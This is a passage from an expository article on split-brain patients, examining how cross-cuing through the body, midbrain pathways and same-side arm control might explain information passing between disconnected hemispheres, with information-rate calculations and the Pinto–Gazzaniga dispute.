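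| Cue | Sending hemisphere | Receiving sense | What it can convey | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the eyes or head | Usually the one that received the object | Position sense in the muscles and joints | Direction | Hold the head still, record eye position and discard trials in which the eyes move |
| Pressing a sharp point into the left hand | Right | Pain or crude touch from the left hand | That the object is sharp | Use blunt objects |
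| Tracing letters on the right hand | Right | Fine touch in the right hand | Part or all of a name | Keep the hands apart |
| Striking an object on the table | Right | Hearing | Hardness, material and rough weight | Use a padded surface and play masking noise |
| Frowning or shaking the head | Right | Feeling in the face and neck | That a guess was wrong | Count only first answers and record muscle activity |
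| Making a shape with the hands or drawing one | Right, at least at first | Sight, and touch if the hands meet | A rough outline or an associated object | Hide the hands and keep them apart |
| Speaking aloud | Left | Hearing | Names, descriptions and some instructions | Require silence and record the speech muscles |
| Making a sign with the right hand | Left | Sight | A hand position to copy | Hide the right hand |

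## How much information cues carry and how long they take

An examiner can easily miss a cue made by a tiny movement, but the patient needs time to send and use it, and the examiner can measure that delay. Gazzaniga and his colleague Steven Hillyard published such measurements in 1971. They flashed one of two possible digits to one side of the screen and timed how long L.B. and C.C. took to name it. According to a letter the two men co-wrote with Volz and others, the patients could name the digit on either side, but took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer when it went to the right hemisphere than when it went straight to the left.

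The delay fits an exchange in which the right hemisphere recognises the digit and some signal reaches the left hemisphere, which picks the matching digit and says it. Baynes, Wessinger and colleagues (1995) point out in *The Emergence of the Capacity to Name Left Visual Field Stimuli* that the right hemisphere might instead be speaking for itself and be slow to start. They cite later tests by Johnson, in which four patients generally took one and a half to two times as long to name letters and numbers on the left as on the right. Johnson concluded that the right hemisphere was doing the naming.

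### Turning a delay into a rate

Naming one of two digits is easier than naming one of eight, so a fair comparison has to take account of the number of possible answers. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, defined the information in a message as −log₂ P, where P is the probability of that message (*Interactive Inference* (2025) gives the formula). An unlikely message therefore carries more information than a likely one. If there are N equally likely options, each has a probability of 1/N, and picking out the right one takes

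I = log₂ N bits.

Two digits carry 1 bit, four carry 2 and eight carry 3. Each doubling of the list adds one bit. Dividing by the added time, Δt, gives a rate:

R = log₂ N / Δt.

Here Δt is how much longer the patient takes than when the left hemisphere receives the digit directly. For L.B. and C.C., one bit in 0.3 seconds is 3.3 bits a second, and one bit in 0.2 seconds is 5. The calculation assumes that the two digits appeared equally often and that the patients always answered correctly. Mistakes would lower the rate. If the right hemisphere also takes longer to read a digit, part of Δt is extra reading time, and the signalling rate is higher than the calculated one.

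People with intact brains also slow down when a stimulus carries more information. In the experiments reported in *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), each extra bit added about 32 milliseconds to reaction time. The patients' delay for one bit was six to nine times as long. The comparison is rough because the 2019 subjects reacted to a sequence of stimuli and did not have to name anything.

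A test with two digits also cannot separate the time it takes to start an exchange from the time it takes to send each bit. If starting the exchange took the whole 200 to 300 milliseconds, a patient would take barely longer to name one of eight digits than one of two.

### Counting to nine

L.B. could accurately name any digit from 2 to 9 flashed to his right hemisphere. His reaction time increased linearly with the size of the digit, which fits his description of counting silently until a number "stood out".

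Suppose the digit is 6, and only the right hemisphere receives it. The left hemisphere counts through a list of possible answers, starting at two. When it reaches six, that number stands out, so the left hemisphere stops counting and L.B. says "six". The same "stop" signal can work for every digit because its timing identifies the digit.

If the eight digits are equally likely, each carries 3 bits, yet L.B. took longer over a 9 than over a 2. This suggests a search through the list, one item at a time. Ordinary choices follow a different pattern called Hick's law, which *Emotions in Pervasive Computing Environments* (2009) gives as RT = b + a·log₂ N, where RT is the reaction time, N is the number of options, and a and b are constants. Under Hick's law, doubling the number of options always adds the same amount of time, whereas counting through a list twice as long takes about twice as long.

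Volz and colleagues describe the straight line but do not give its slope, so calculating L.B.'s rate in bits per second requires assuming how fast he counted. If he counted four numbers a second, beginning at 2, he would reach 2 in a quarter of a second and 9 in two seconds, an average of about 1.1 seconds over the eight digits. Three bits in that time is about 2.7 bits a second, somewhat slower than the choice between two digits. If he counted six numbers a second, the rate would be 4 bits a second, so the comparison depends on the guessed speed.

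Counting through a longer list would take too long at any plausible speed. Identifying one object name out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, but at four names a second the average search would last about two minutes. Repeatedly halving the list, as a good player does in twenty questions, would be much quicker. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough for a thousand names, and at 200 to 300 milliseconds each they would take two or three seconds. L.B. does not seem to have done this even with digits, because his times climbed steadily from 2 to 9, which halving would not produce. Halving requires the right hemisphere to answer questions such as "is it more than five?", while counting only requires it to recognise a match.

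To send a stop signal, the right hemisphere would have to follow the count. Silent counting might slightly move the tongue or throat, and both hemispheres might feel that. Digits may be especially suitable for this kind of cuing. *Numerical processing in the two hemispheres* describes the psychologist Stanislas Dehaene's triple-code model, in which each hemisphere can represent a written digit and its quantity, but only the left can represent the number word. If the model is right, the right hemisphere could follow the count as a growing quantity without the words.

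But the 1971 experiment left open whether the signal passed through the muscles or the brain. Myers later tested L.B. and, in *Cognitive Transfer from Right to Left Hemisphere* (1984), favoured the brain as the route. He compared what reached the left hemisphere to a word on the tip of one's tongue. A vague impression of the digit may be too weak to produce its name but strong enough for L.B. to recognise the name as he goes through the numbers. On this account, the left hemisphere compares each number with an impression it already has, so there is no stop signal.

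### Why a list helps

Myers's own tests show how much a patient's success depends on knowing the list of possible answers. Patients held their heads still with a bite bar and turned their eyes as far left as they would go, so a picture placed beyond that point stayed in the left half of the visual field. Myers told L.B. only that he would see drawings of common objects, and showed him eight of them three times each. L.B. named none. Myers then let him look at the drawings freely and told him their names. When Myers repeated the test, L.B. named all eight.

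The drawings were the same on both occasions, and the routes between the hemispheres presumably were too. The first time, a drawing could have shown any common object. The second time, the left hemisphere had a list of eight candidates, so 3 bits were enough to identify the drawing. L.B. did not need such a list for digits or letters, probably because those categories are already small. In another test, he could name only the common primary colours on a colour wheel and guessed poorly at brown and orange.

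N.G. couldn't name digits shown to her right hemisphere without seeing the possible digits beforehand, even when there were only two. After rehearsing them, she was correct in 100% of trials with two possibilities, 62% with three and 29% with eight.

If only k different signals can reach the left hemisphere, and it always gives the same answer to the same signal, it can give at most k different answers. With N equally likely options, its expected score is then at most k/N. With two signals, such as a movement and no movement, N.G. could expect to score up to 100% with two digits, 67% with three and 25% with eight. All three of her scores, each from 24 trials, were within one trial of these figures. Myers also suggested that a single cue might have prompted her answers. In a separate block with eight digits, N.G. named 42% correctly, which is more than expected from two signals, so she may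 sometimes have had slightly more information.

N.G. also had long runs of trials with two letters in which she called each letter by the other's name. Her naming score would be close to zero because she matched the signals to the wrong names. But she was telling the letters apart almost perfectly, so nearly one bit of information was getting across on each trial.

Location is easier to cue because the direction of an eye movement already matches the position of a button. A single eye movement can therefore indicate one of ten buttons in a row, which carries about 3.3 bits, slightly more than one of eight digits. Objects have no natural order that eye direction could match in this way.

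A long enough series of cues could in principle identify any object, but the hemispheres would need to share a code for it. There is an early hint of how slow this might be. Baynes and colleagues describe a 1968 report in which L.B. named six of eight items on his left about 20 seconds after seeing them for at least five seconds, though it remained uncertain whether the items had stayed out of the right half of his visual field.

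### J.W. begins to name pictures

J.W. was a harder case because he began to name things that were not on any list. He had his callosotomy in 1979. In the autumn of 1990, while researchers were checking equipment, he named pictures shown for long periods to his right hemisphere. The researchers had been testing him almost every week since mid-1988 and had not seen him do this before.

Baynes and colleagues confirmed it with a device that tracked J.W.'s eye and shifted the image whenever the eye moved, so that a picture on his left stayed there. He named 21% of 28 colour pictures of people and objects from the laboratory, and 26% of 100 line drawings. He did just as well when drawings were shown for 150 milliseconds as for five seconds. With printed words, he scored between 15% and 48%, and did better with large type. He often said that he didn't know or had seen nothing, and he complained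 that the pictures went by too fast, sometimes while one was still on the screen.

The researchers considered whether information was crossing inside the brain, the right hemisphere was cuing the left, or the right hemisphere had begun to control speech. J.W.'s surgeon had left his anterior commissure intact, so information could have crossed there instead of through deeper structures.

To test whether information crossed between the hemispheres, they showed J.W. pairs of letter strings and asked whether they looked alike. When both strings were on the same side, he was right 77% of the time on the left and 69% on the right. With one string on each side, he was right 55% of the time, no better than chance. He also failed to judge whether strings on opposite sides sounded alike. Detailed information about letters or sounds was evidently not reaching the other hemisphere, though vaguer information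 might have been.

To test for cuing, J.W. was asked to name digits aloud, first from a set of only 1 and 2 and eventually from a set of 1 to 8. Nobody told him which digits were in a set, but his left hemisphere could learn them from the trials on the right, where he was almost perfect. The table gives his scores for digits on the left and the smallest number of different signals that could produce each score according to the k/N bound.

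| Digits in the set | Best expected score with two signals | J.W.'s score on the left | Fewest signals needed for his score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% | 2 |
| 3 | 67% | 88% | 3 |
| 4 | 50% | 82% | 4 |
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 3 |
| 6 | 33% | 56% | 4 |
| 7 | 29% | 45% | 4 |
| 8 | 25% | 58% | 5 |

Each score comes from 50 to 72 trials, so luck could shift the last column by about one signal. Still, J.W. had clearly improved. In a study published in 1987, he had been right about half the time with four digits, which two signals could explain.

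The researchers then replaced the 2 with a 9, but only on the left. J.W. saw a 9 there 68 times and never said "nine", always giving a digit from the set his left hemisphere had seen. Yet he could recognise a 9. In a final run containing only 8s and 9s, he was right on 85% of the trials on the left, after calling the first two 9s "4". So his left hemisphere was using some signal to choose from a list, and the signal did not reveal that the list was wrong. J.W. did say several times that some trials seemed "different".

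J.W. nearly always recognised a 1, said "4" and "5" too often, and was rarely right about 6, 7 or 8. To explain this, Baynes and colleagues proposed that his right hemisphere was slightly moving a finger of his right hand, which the left hemisphere could feel. Five fingers would allow about five signals. The researchers had been watching his hands, but they inferred the code only from his mistakes. They also thought the mistakes made counting unlikely, though they hadn't recorded his reaction times. Some visual information may also have crossed between the hemispheres, since J.W. sometimes called a 7 a "1".

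Finger signals cannot easily explain how J.W. named the drawings. He correctly named about 26 different ones, which would take at least 26 signals, and his left hemisphere had no list of a hundred drawings to match the signals to. He might have used a sequence of signals, but then the hemispheres would have needed a code for everyday objects. Baynes and colleagues therefore concluded that the right hemisphere must have gained some control of speech. Some drawings may have been easier to guess because they came from a set of 260 that researchers had used with J.W. for about ten years, but he did about as well with the new colour pictures.

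In another experiment, which put the two hemispheres in conflict, researchers told J.W. to say an unrelated word, such as "book", whenever he saw the next word on the screen. They then showed that word to only one hemisphere. If it appeared on the left, only the right hemisphere could connect the instruction with the word. When the word had first appeared on the left, J.W. gave the substitute on 55% of the trials in which it appeared there again, and on 20% of trials with other words on the left. When the word appeared on the right, he read it out.

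The right hemisphere influenced what J.W. said, but that doesn't prove it was speaking. The researchers argued that a single signal meaning "that's the word" would have been easy to send, so he should have scored higher than 55% if he had been relying on cues. This assumes he would have used a cue as well here as he did with digits. The result also rests on 20 trials of each kind and only just reaches statistical significance. The researchers explained his overall performance as a combination of some speech by the right hemisphere and signals from his hand.

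### Two hundred million fibres

The 3 to 5 bits a second of the two-digit test can't be compared directly with Sperry's estimate of over 200 million fibres in the corpus callosum, because a count of fibres doesn't measure how much information they carry. That depends on how often each fibre's signals vary, how reliable they are, and how much they repeat those of neighbouring fibres. For the same reason, counting the simulated connections between two parts of an emulated brain would not show how much information passes between them.

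The optic nerve offers a rough way to estimate the callosum's capacity. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that about a million fibres from the retina carry some 10 million bits a second, or about 10 bits each. If callosal fibres carried as much, the callosum could pass 2 billion bits a second. Callosal fibres may well carry far less, and many may carry much the same information. But even a thousandth of that capacity would be about half a million times the rate at which L.B. and C.C. received a digit.

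Zheng and Meister, whose survey the same paper discusses, estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits a second and that human behaviour puts out about 10. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the smaller figure covers only differences that change the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, it counts which key someone presses but not slight variations in how they press it. By that measure, the patients passed information between their hemispheres at a third to a half of the rate of human behaviour in general.

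A naming test cannot reveal more than this, because people give only one word at a time. Myers says a signal takes a matter of milliseconds to cross between intact hemispheres. If we assume 5 milliseconds, the formula used for L.B. and C.C. would give 200 bits a second for an intact callosum, a tiny fraction of what its 200 million fibres could carry. The test measures only the naming of the digit, and leaves out everything else that might cross in that time, such as the digit's colour, size and position and the rest of the scene.

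Cues from the left hemisphere to the right can be faster, since the left hemisphere can speak. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for its words. The right hemisphere probably receives less than that from the patient's own speech, because its grasp of grammar is limited.

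Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that Zheng and Meister's figure applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a person processes. If they are right, naming tests may miss much of what the hemispheres exchange through the body. L.B. knew that he was counting, but a patient carrying a full tray in both hands continuously adjusts each hand to changes in weight and tilt caused by the other, without having to put any of it into words.

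## Drawings that combine what each hemisphere knows

Unlike a frown or a small finger movement, a pencil mark stays on the page. Both hemispheres can see it for as long as the patient looks at it, and either can add to it. In 1995, Gazzaniga and the psychologist Alan Kingstone published an experiment in which marks on paper nearly convinced them that an idea had passed from one hemisphere to the other inside a patient's brain.

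Researchers flashed the word "bow" to one of J.W.'s hemispheres and "arrow" to the other, then asked him to draw what he saw. He drew a bow and arrow with his left hand, although the right hemisphere, which mainly controls that hand, had received only one of the words. Gazzaniga recalls in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) that the result surprised him. One hemisphere seemed to have obtained both words, combined them and directed the drawing.

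Few patients could have done the task. J.W.'s right hemisphere had limited grammar, but Baynes and colleagues had established that it understood written words. Gazzaniga writes in the 1998 article that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language, and that the first patients he studied were unusual in this respect.

### Why "bow" and "arrow" were a poor choice

A bow and an arrow belong together, so someone who draws one and then the other produces much the same picture as someone who has thought of the pair. To distinguish the two cases, the experimenters needed words whose combined meaning looks nothing like the separate ones, such as "hot" and "dog." Someone who reads both words together may draw a sausage in a bun instead of a dog and something hot.

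According to Volz and colleagues, J.W.'s left hand first drew a fire for "hot", the word his right hemisphere had received, and then drew a dog on top of it for "dog", the word his left hemisphere had received. He never drew the food that the two words name together. Gazzaniga describes a similar result with "sky" and "scraper", in which the patient drew a sky above a comb-like scraper instead of a tall building.

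To check whether J.W. could combine words at all, Gazzaniga flashed "fire" and then "arm" to the right hemisphere alone. The left hand drew a rifle, not an arm in flames, so the right hemisphere could combine two words into a new meaning when it received both. Gazzaniga concludes that each hemisphere could do this, although the trial he describes tested only the right. The words also came one after the other, which may have made them easier to read as a compound. Still, J.W. most likely never combined "hot" and "dog" to mean a sausage because the words went to different hemispheres.

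### A dog on a fire, or a dog panting

The published descriptions of the "hot" and "dog" drawing differ. Miller and Kingstone (2005), in *Taking the high road on subcortical transfer*, describe a dog panting in the heat, which does not match the description in the letter by Volz and colleagues. Michael Miller co-wrote both, so they may describe drawings from different trials. In both descriptions, J.W. drew the words literally and never drew the food.

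The hemispheres could produce a fire with a dog on top if each drew only its own word. A panting dog is harder to explain, because the panting shows that the dog is hot, and a hemisphere that had received only "dog" or only "hot" had no reason to draw that.

The hemispheres could have shared information through the page. If the left hemisphere drew the dog first, the right hemisphere could have seen it and added a tongue to express "hot." Or some vague sense of heat may have crossed inside the brain. Having J.W. draw with a pen that leaves no visible mark, and with his hand out of sight, would help decide between these explanations. If he still drew a panting dog, the right hemisphere could not have been responding to a dog on the page.

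### Two hemispheres taking turns with one hand

Gazzaniga concluded that the integration had happened "on the paper, not in the brain". One hemisphere drew its object, and then the other gained control of the same hand and drew its own object over it.

If this is right, J.W.'s left hemisphere must have been able to draw with his left hand, a form of ipsilateral motor control. That seems to conflict with Gazzaniga's statement, in the same 1998 article, that only the opposite hemisphere can control the hand and fingers. But a person can make a crude drawing by gripping the pencil and moving the upper arm, and either hemisphere can help move the upper arm.

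Miller and Kingstone tested the idea directly and found that each hemisphere could draw words with either hand. The hemispheres could therefore have taken turns, but this doesn't show that they did so whenever J.W. drew a combined picture. The order in which he drew is further evidence, because if the left hand started with the fire, it started with the word given to the hemisphere that normally controls it.

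It is less clear why the same thing did not happen in Sperry's experiment with the dollar sign, where the patient's left hand drew only the symbol that the right hemisphere had received. If the left hemisphere had taken over the hand, a question mark should also have appeared. One difference is that Sperry's patient drew with his hand out of sight, so neither hemisphere could see the marks. J.W. had also probably had more time since his operation to learn to control either hand with either hemisphere.

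### Sergent's evidence that meanings cross

The 1995 experiment responded to the neuropsychologist Justine Sergent's 1990 claim that deeper brain structures could carry abstract information between the hemispheres, such as the value of a number, even if they could not carry its appearance. If she was right, the idea of a bow could have reached J.W.'s other hemisphere without the letters that spelled it.

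Her evidence came mainly from L.B., N.G. and a third patient from the West Coast series, A.A. She showed them one digit on each side of the screen. All three did better than chance at judging which digit was higher. According to Marcel (1994), in *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?*, they did not do better than chance at judging whether the two were the same. But Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga (1994), in *The disconnection syndrome*, say that L.B. could make both judgements.

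Seymour and colleagues noticed that a patient could do well on the first task by using only one of the digits. Suppose the left hemisphere receives a 2. Most of the other digits from 1 to 9 are higher, so the best guess is that the digit on the other side is higher. If the two digits always differ and all pairs are equally likely, the chance that this guess is right for a digit d below 5 is

(9 − d) / 8.

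That gives 100% for a 1 or 9, 87.5% for a 2 or 8, 75% for a 3 or 7, 62.5% for a 4 or 6, and 50% for a 5. The average over all nine digits is 78%.

J.W. scored 73% with his right hand and 78% with his left, and he told the researchers that he was using this strategy. They then used only pairs one unit apart, such as 3 and 4, and stopped scoring trials that contained a 1 or a 9. A 3 was now as likely to appear with a 2 as with a 4, so knowing one digit no longer helped. J.W.'s scores fell to 49% and 56%, neither reliably better than chance. D.R. scored 51%. V.P., a third patient, scored slightly but reliably above chance, at 57% with one hand and 60% with the other, but scans showed that the surgeon had left some of her callosal fibres intact.

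Sergent had suggested that the patients needed more time than a brief flash allowed. Seymour and colleagues therefore kept the digits on the screen until J.W. answered, using equipment that moved the image with his eye. He looked at them for about three times as long and was right on 55% of trials, still no better than chance.

None of this fully refutes Sergent's results. Seymour and colleagues acknowledge that some of her patients' scores were above 78%, and J.W. and D.R. may have had less transfer than L.B. and N.G. The drawings do not explain her results either, because her patients answered within two seconds and left nothing on paper for the other hemisphere to see. Gazzaniga and Kingstone showed how a combined answer could arise without a combined thought, but they used a different task and a different patient.

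Seymour and colleagues speculated about a mechanism that would work without paper. Each hemisphere might be readier to respond when its own digit was larger, and the readier one might then produce the movement. The information would be combined only when the hemispheres competed to move, so the answer would depend on both digits even though neither hemisphere had any information about the other's. The researchers thought L.B. might be especially good at this.

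Even if meanings crossed in Sergent's patients, they may not have experienced both digits together. Marcel points out that A.A. and N.G. could not draw the digit on the left or point to a matching one, and that L.B. could do so only after two to five seconds, longer than he took to answer in the experiment. The patients had taken part in tests for more than twenty years, and Marcel suspected that they might be guessing without being asked. When he telephoned Sergent, she told him, "I doubt very much that they were simultaneously conscious of both fields."

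### Reading the finished page

Suppose J.W.'s right hemisphere received only "bow" and his left only "arrow". As he looks over the finished drawing, each object falls at some point in each half of his visual field. His left hemisphere then sees the bow, so he can say that he has drawn a bow and arrow, and his right hemisphere sees the arrow. Both hemispheres can now correctly believe that the drawing shows a bow and arrow.

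This is partly common input, but it is also cross-cuing, because each hemisphere made some of the marks that the other sees. The hemisphere that drew the bow only had to follow the instruction to draw, and did not need to intend the bow as a message.

Two people could come to agree in the same way, like the customer service employees who forward every message to one another. If one person reads "bow" and draws a bow, and another adds an arrow, the second may work out which word the first read, but he has not had her experience of reading it.

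So the agreement between J.W.'s hemispheres does not show that they share an experience. It does not show that he is two subjects either, since one person can learn from her own marks in the same way. For example, someone who finds her own old shopping list can learn from it that she needed eggs, even if she doesn't remember writing it.

Downey counts a content as access conscious if it guides action, affects thought and is available for report. The drawn bow meets this standard once J.W. has looked at it and can talk about it. But the flashed word is a different content, because it had a colour, a size and a typeface that the sketch doesn't reproduce.

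An examiner could test how much information passed between J.W.'s hemispheres through the drawing by showing each word in either red or green. J.W. would draw the objects in pencil, then name both objects and the colour of each word. If the information passed only through the page, he should name both objects but only guess the colour of the word on the left. The examiner would have to consider that J.W.'s right hemisphere might be producing some of the speech.

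A drawing can also leave it unclear which word it stands for. A fire might stand for "hot", "burn", "camp" or "danger", so a left hemisphere that had received "dog" and then saw a drawing of a fire would have to guess the other word, much as L.B.'s left hemisphere had to guess what a triangle stood for. Writing avoids most of this ambiguity. Gazzaniga mentions a left-handed patient, studied by Baynes, who spoke from her left hemisphere but could write only from her right. If she wrote down a word that only her right hemisphere had received and then looked at it, her left hemisphere could read the word aloud.

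Drawing is a slow way to send a word. A sketch that picks out one object in a thousand (about 10 bits) and takes ten seconds conveys about one bit a second, well below the rate that L.B. and C.C. managed with two digits. But the left hemisphere can recognise a sketch of a bow without a list of possible answers, and it can look again if the first glance was not enough.

A later case suggests that taking time may help more generally. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) reports on a split-brain patient, DDC, who was very poor at matching two items on opposite sides of the centre of the screen, yet felt very confident about his answers. When a second task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time, he could combine information from the two sides. The researchers propose that the intact brain has a fast, automatic route through the splenium, at the back of the corpus callosum,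 and that a slow, deliberate and conscious route also exists. But working in steps also gives one hemisphere time to act and the other time to sense the result. Unless the experimenters blocked every such cue, some of the information may have passed between DDC's hemispheres through his actions and senses.

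## Telling cross-cuing apart from pathways inside the brain

DDC was already central to a dispute over how split-brain patients can answer with either hand. In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, Pinto, de Haan and colleagues (2017) tested him and a second patient, DDV, and concluded that the surgery divides what a patient perceives without creating two conscious perceivers. Critics replied that two separate perceivers could have given the same answers by signalling to each other through the body. The argument about consciousness therefore came to include the question of whether information passed between the hemispheres through the body or inside the brain.

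### Answers that did not depend on the hand

On the textbook account, a patient can report a stimulus on the left only with the left hand, and one on the right only with the right hand or in speech. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, because the effect of how the patient answers depends on where the stimulus appears. Pinto and colleagues looked for this interaction using many trials, a fixed choice of answers and an eye tracker to check that each stimulus fell in the intended half of the visual field.

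In the first experiment, both patients, who had been operated on at least a decade earlier, had to report whether something had appeared and where. According to Rosen (2018), in *One Brain. Two Minds?*, they detected it almost perfectly and located it well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or the voice. No way of answering worked better for one side than for the other.

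Only DDC took part in the follow-up experiments. He could compare two stimuli in the same half of the visual field but not in opposite halves. He was better at matching pictures when they appeared on the left, and much better at matching them to names when they appeared on the right. Again, it made no difference which hand he used or whether he spoke. He was more confident when he answered correctly, which the researchers took as a sign that he was aware of what he was reporting.

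The blogger Neuroskeptic reports in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?* that the patients also said they saw the whole visual field, controlled the whole body and had noticed no second conscious agent since the operation. But if the left hemisphere produced those statements, they give little evidence of what the right hemisphere experiences.

### Why Pinto and colleagues ruled out cuing

Pinto and colleagues gave four reasons for thinking that cross-cuing could not explain these results. First, they thought a cue could carry about one bit, less than most of their tasks required, and cited the study of J.W. by Baynes and colleagues. Downey replies that the same study describes J.W. getting better at cuing over time. J.W.'s scores with eight digits also required at least five different signals, or about 2.3 bits, if he was relying on signals alone.

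The information DDC needed also depended on how many answers he could choose from. If an experimenter has a hundred pictures but shows both hemispheres four possible answers on each trial, identifying the correct one takes only 2 bits.

Their second reason for doubting cross-cuing was that the details of the pictures had evidently stayed on one side. If DDC's hemispheres were cuing each other, he should have been able to compare two shapes across the centre, and his scores should not have depended so heavily on the side where a picture appeared. Downey answers that imperfect cuing is still cuing. One would also expect this pattern if a cue conveyed only an answer. When DDC had to match a picture on the left, his right hemisphere could do all the matching and then signal which option was correct, so the left hemisphere could report that choice without receiving the picture. His score would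 then depend on which hemisphere did the matching and hardly at all on how he answered.

This reasoning removes the objection, but it does not favour cuing over a pathway inside the brain, because such a pathway could also carry an answer without carrying an image.

The third reason was that the experiment prevented the patient's hands from touching and the researchers saw no cues. Downey notes that researchers have often discovered a cue only after further experiments. Rosen summarises a more specific complaint from Volz and Gazzaniga's 2017 review, which began the exchange. The eye tracker checked that the patient was looking at the centre when the stimulus appeared, but nobody monitored his eyes while he was answering.

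That gap matters most for the reports of location. In Gazzaniga's dark-room experiment, after a light went out, L.B. and N.G. found its position with the right hand by first looking towards it. DDC and DDV could have used the same cue without years of practice or any private code.

### The argument about speed

The fourth reason, the patient's response time, is the hardest to answer. A coloured circle appeared on one side, and he reported its colour with one hand or the other. He was not significantly slower when the circle and the hand were on opposite sides. L.B. and C.C., by contrast, had been clearly slower to name a digit on the left.

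Volz and colleagues give two explanations. After many years the patients might have learned to cross-cue very quickly, or the hemisphere that received the circle might have moved the hand on its own side, so that no information had to cross between the hemispheres. Downey goes further and sees no principled reason why a route through the body, once the patient has mastered it, should be slower than the corpus callosum.

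Cross-cuing takes time because a command must travel to a muscle, the muscle must move, and a signal must return to the brain. Practice can shorten the time the patient takes to interpret the signal, but it cannot eliminate the time these steps take. Still, an experiment could easily miss a delay of a few tens of milliseconds, so failing to find a significant difference does not show that the times were equal. The result is therefore strong evidence against a slow method, such as L.B.'s counting, but only weak evidence against a quick movement of the eyes or face.

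Volz and colleagues also point out that Pinto's group did not publish reaction times for the experiments with spoken answers. Those times would be more useful, because a hemisphere's control of the hand on its own side cannot help the patient speak. If DDC named things on the left as quickly as things on the right, that would count against both slow cuing and the explanation based on hand control.

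Pinto, Lamme and de Haan replied in *Cross-cueing cannot explain unified control in split-brain patients* (2017). According to Rosen, they argued that cuing could not account for the missing interaction, but allowed that a route beneath the cortex might. They also complained that nobody had defined cross-cuing clearly, and Volz and colleagues agreed. The complaint is serious because if a cue can be too small to see and too fast to time, no ordinary behavioural test can provide evidence against cross-cuing.

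The two sides also disagree about whether the patients had any reason to learn subtle cues. Volz and colleagues had pointed to the need to avoid sudden obstacles. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto's group argues that ordinary eye and head movements keep both hemispheres fully informed, so the patients have no problem to solve. Turning to look solves most of the problem, but it takes time, and there may not be enough when an obstacle appears in the road.

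### Did identity cross, or only location?

The two camps describe the main result differently. Volz and colleagues write that the patient could locate but not identify a stimulus when the hemisphere that had not seen it had to answer. According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, however the patient answered, recognition of location, orientation and identity was well above chance across the whole visual field.

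DDC's scores may be consistent with both descriptions. He was far better at attaching names to pictures on the right, but his performance on the left was still above chance. Volz and colleagues seem to emphasise the drop between the two sides, and Pinto and colleagues the ability that remained. His score on the left, between chance and near-perfect, suggests that some information about identity was available there, though much less than on the right. That score could have come from a crude signal, a short list of options or a right hemisphere with a little control of speech.

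### Through the midbrain

Corballis and colleagues (2018), whose letter Rosen also summarises, thought both camps had paid too much attention to cross-cuing. They argued for a "second visual system" that the surgery leaves intact. It runs from the superior colliculi in the midbrain, through the pulvinar in the thalamus, to the parietal lobes. A small bundle of fibres, the collicular commissure, connects the left and right colliculi.

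The idea goes back to Colwyn Trevarthen's experiments on split-brain monkeys in the 1960s. He distinguished focal vision, which handles details of shape, colour and pattern, from ambient vision, which guides posture and attention in the space around the body. If the cortex processes focal vision and the midbrain contributes to ambient vision, cutting the corpus callosum should divide a patient's perception of detail but leave some sense of the surrounding space undivided.

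Johnson reports that Meikle's cats could transfer a brightness discrimination from one eye to the other until he also cut the connections in the midbrain. When Trevarthen extended the cut into a monkey's midbrain, learning about colour no longer transferred, although a temporary effect of brightness remained. Gazzaniga's monkeys, however, could still reach accurately after a cut as deep as the medulla. So the midbrain may carry some visual information between the hemispheres without being necessary for reaching, which could depend on the position of the eyes and head instead.

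Trevarthen and Sperry then tested human patients and published the results in 1973. Under certain conditions, the patients could relate things in the two halves of the visual field and talk about events only on the left. According to Johnson, the stimuli had to be large, long-lasting, far out to the sides and changing in position, size, shape, brightness or colour. The patients also had to spread their attention widely, and anything that disturbed this disrupted the effect. Small shapes that appear for a tenth of a second meet few of these conditions, so the 1973 results do not by themselves explain DDC's answers.

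Two later findings are harder to explain by cross-cuing. De Haan and colleagues describe an experiment in which patients saw two tilted lines with a gap between them and judged whether the lines would meet if extended or run parallel. They were very accurate even when the lines were on opposite sides of the visual field. Patients could also tell whether two dots, one on each side, flashed in a sequence that looks like one moving dot. These judgements depend on precise positions or timing, which a frown or a finger movement could hardly convey. Yet most of the same patients fail to judge whether two shapes on opposite sides are alike.

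Uddin and colleagues scanned a patient whose major commissures, including the callosum, had all been cut. They found that activity in at least two pairs of matching regions on opposite sides of the brain was as closely correlated as in people with intact brains. But the correlation does not show what information, if any, passes between the regions, because both might be responding to the same signal from the brain stem.

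Holtzman and colleagues (1981) found that both hemispheres had a map of the whole visual scene that could direct attention, but they distinguished this map from the information a patient uses to state explicitly where a stimulus is. A location signal that crosses through the midbrain might therefore turn a patient's attention to the left without allowing him to say where he is attending. Pinto's patients reported location both in speech and by hand, so if the midbrain was responsible, it must have carried enough information for an explicit report.

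### The arm on the same side

Ipsilateral motor control would let the right hemisphere point to the answer with the right arm, so no information would need to pass between the hemispheres before the patient responded.

De Haan and colleagues cite several findings in favour of the idea that a hemisphere can guide the arm on its own side. When healthy people move one arm, both hemispheres become active. Damage to one hemisphere can cause problems with the arm on the same side. Recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain show that one hemisphere represents the movements of both arms in similar ways. As they point out, none of this proves that a hemisphere could guide the arm on its own side without help. In most of these cases the other hemisphere was also working.

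An experiment by Levy, Trevarthen and Sperry fits the hypothesis well. They showed patients composite faces, each made from the left half of one face and the right half of another. When patients had to pick out a matching face, they mostly chose the one that matched the left half, with either hand, but when they had to give a name, they mostly named the person shown in the right half. On this explanation, the right hemisphere took charge of matching and moved whichever arm the experimenter had asked for, while the left hemisphere took charge of naming.

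Pinto's group rejects this explanation of their results because they see very little evidence that a hemisphere can control the same-side arm finely enough to point. But the precision needed depends on how far apart the answers are. Reaching towards one of two widely spaced pictures is easier than striking one of Gazzaniga's centimetre-wide levers, and even with those levers, the monkeys' same-side hands reached roughly the right place.

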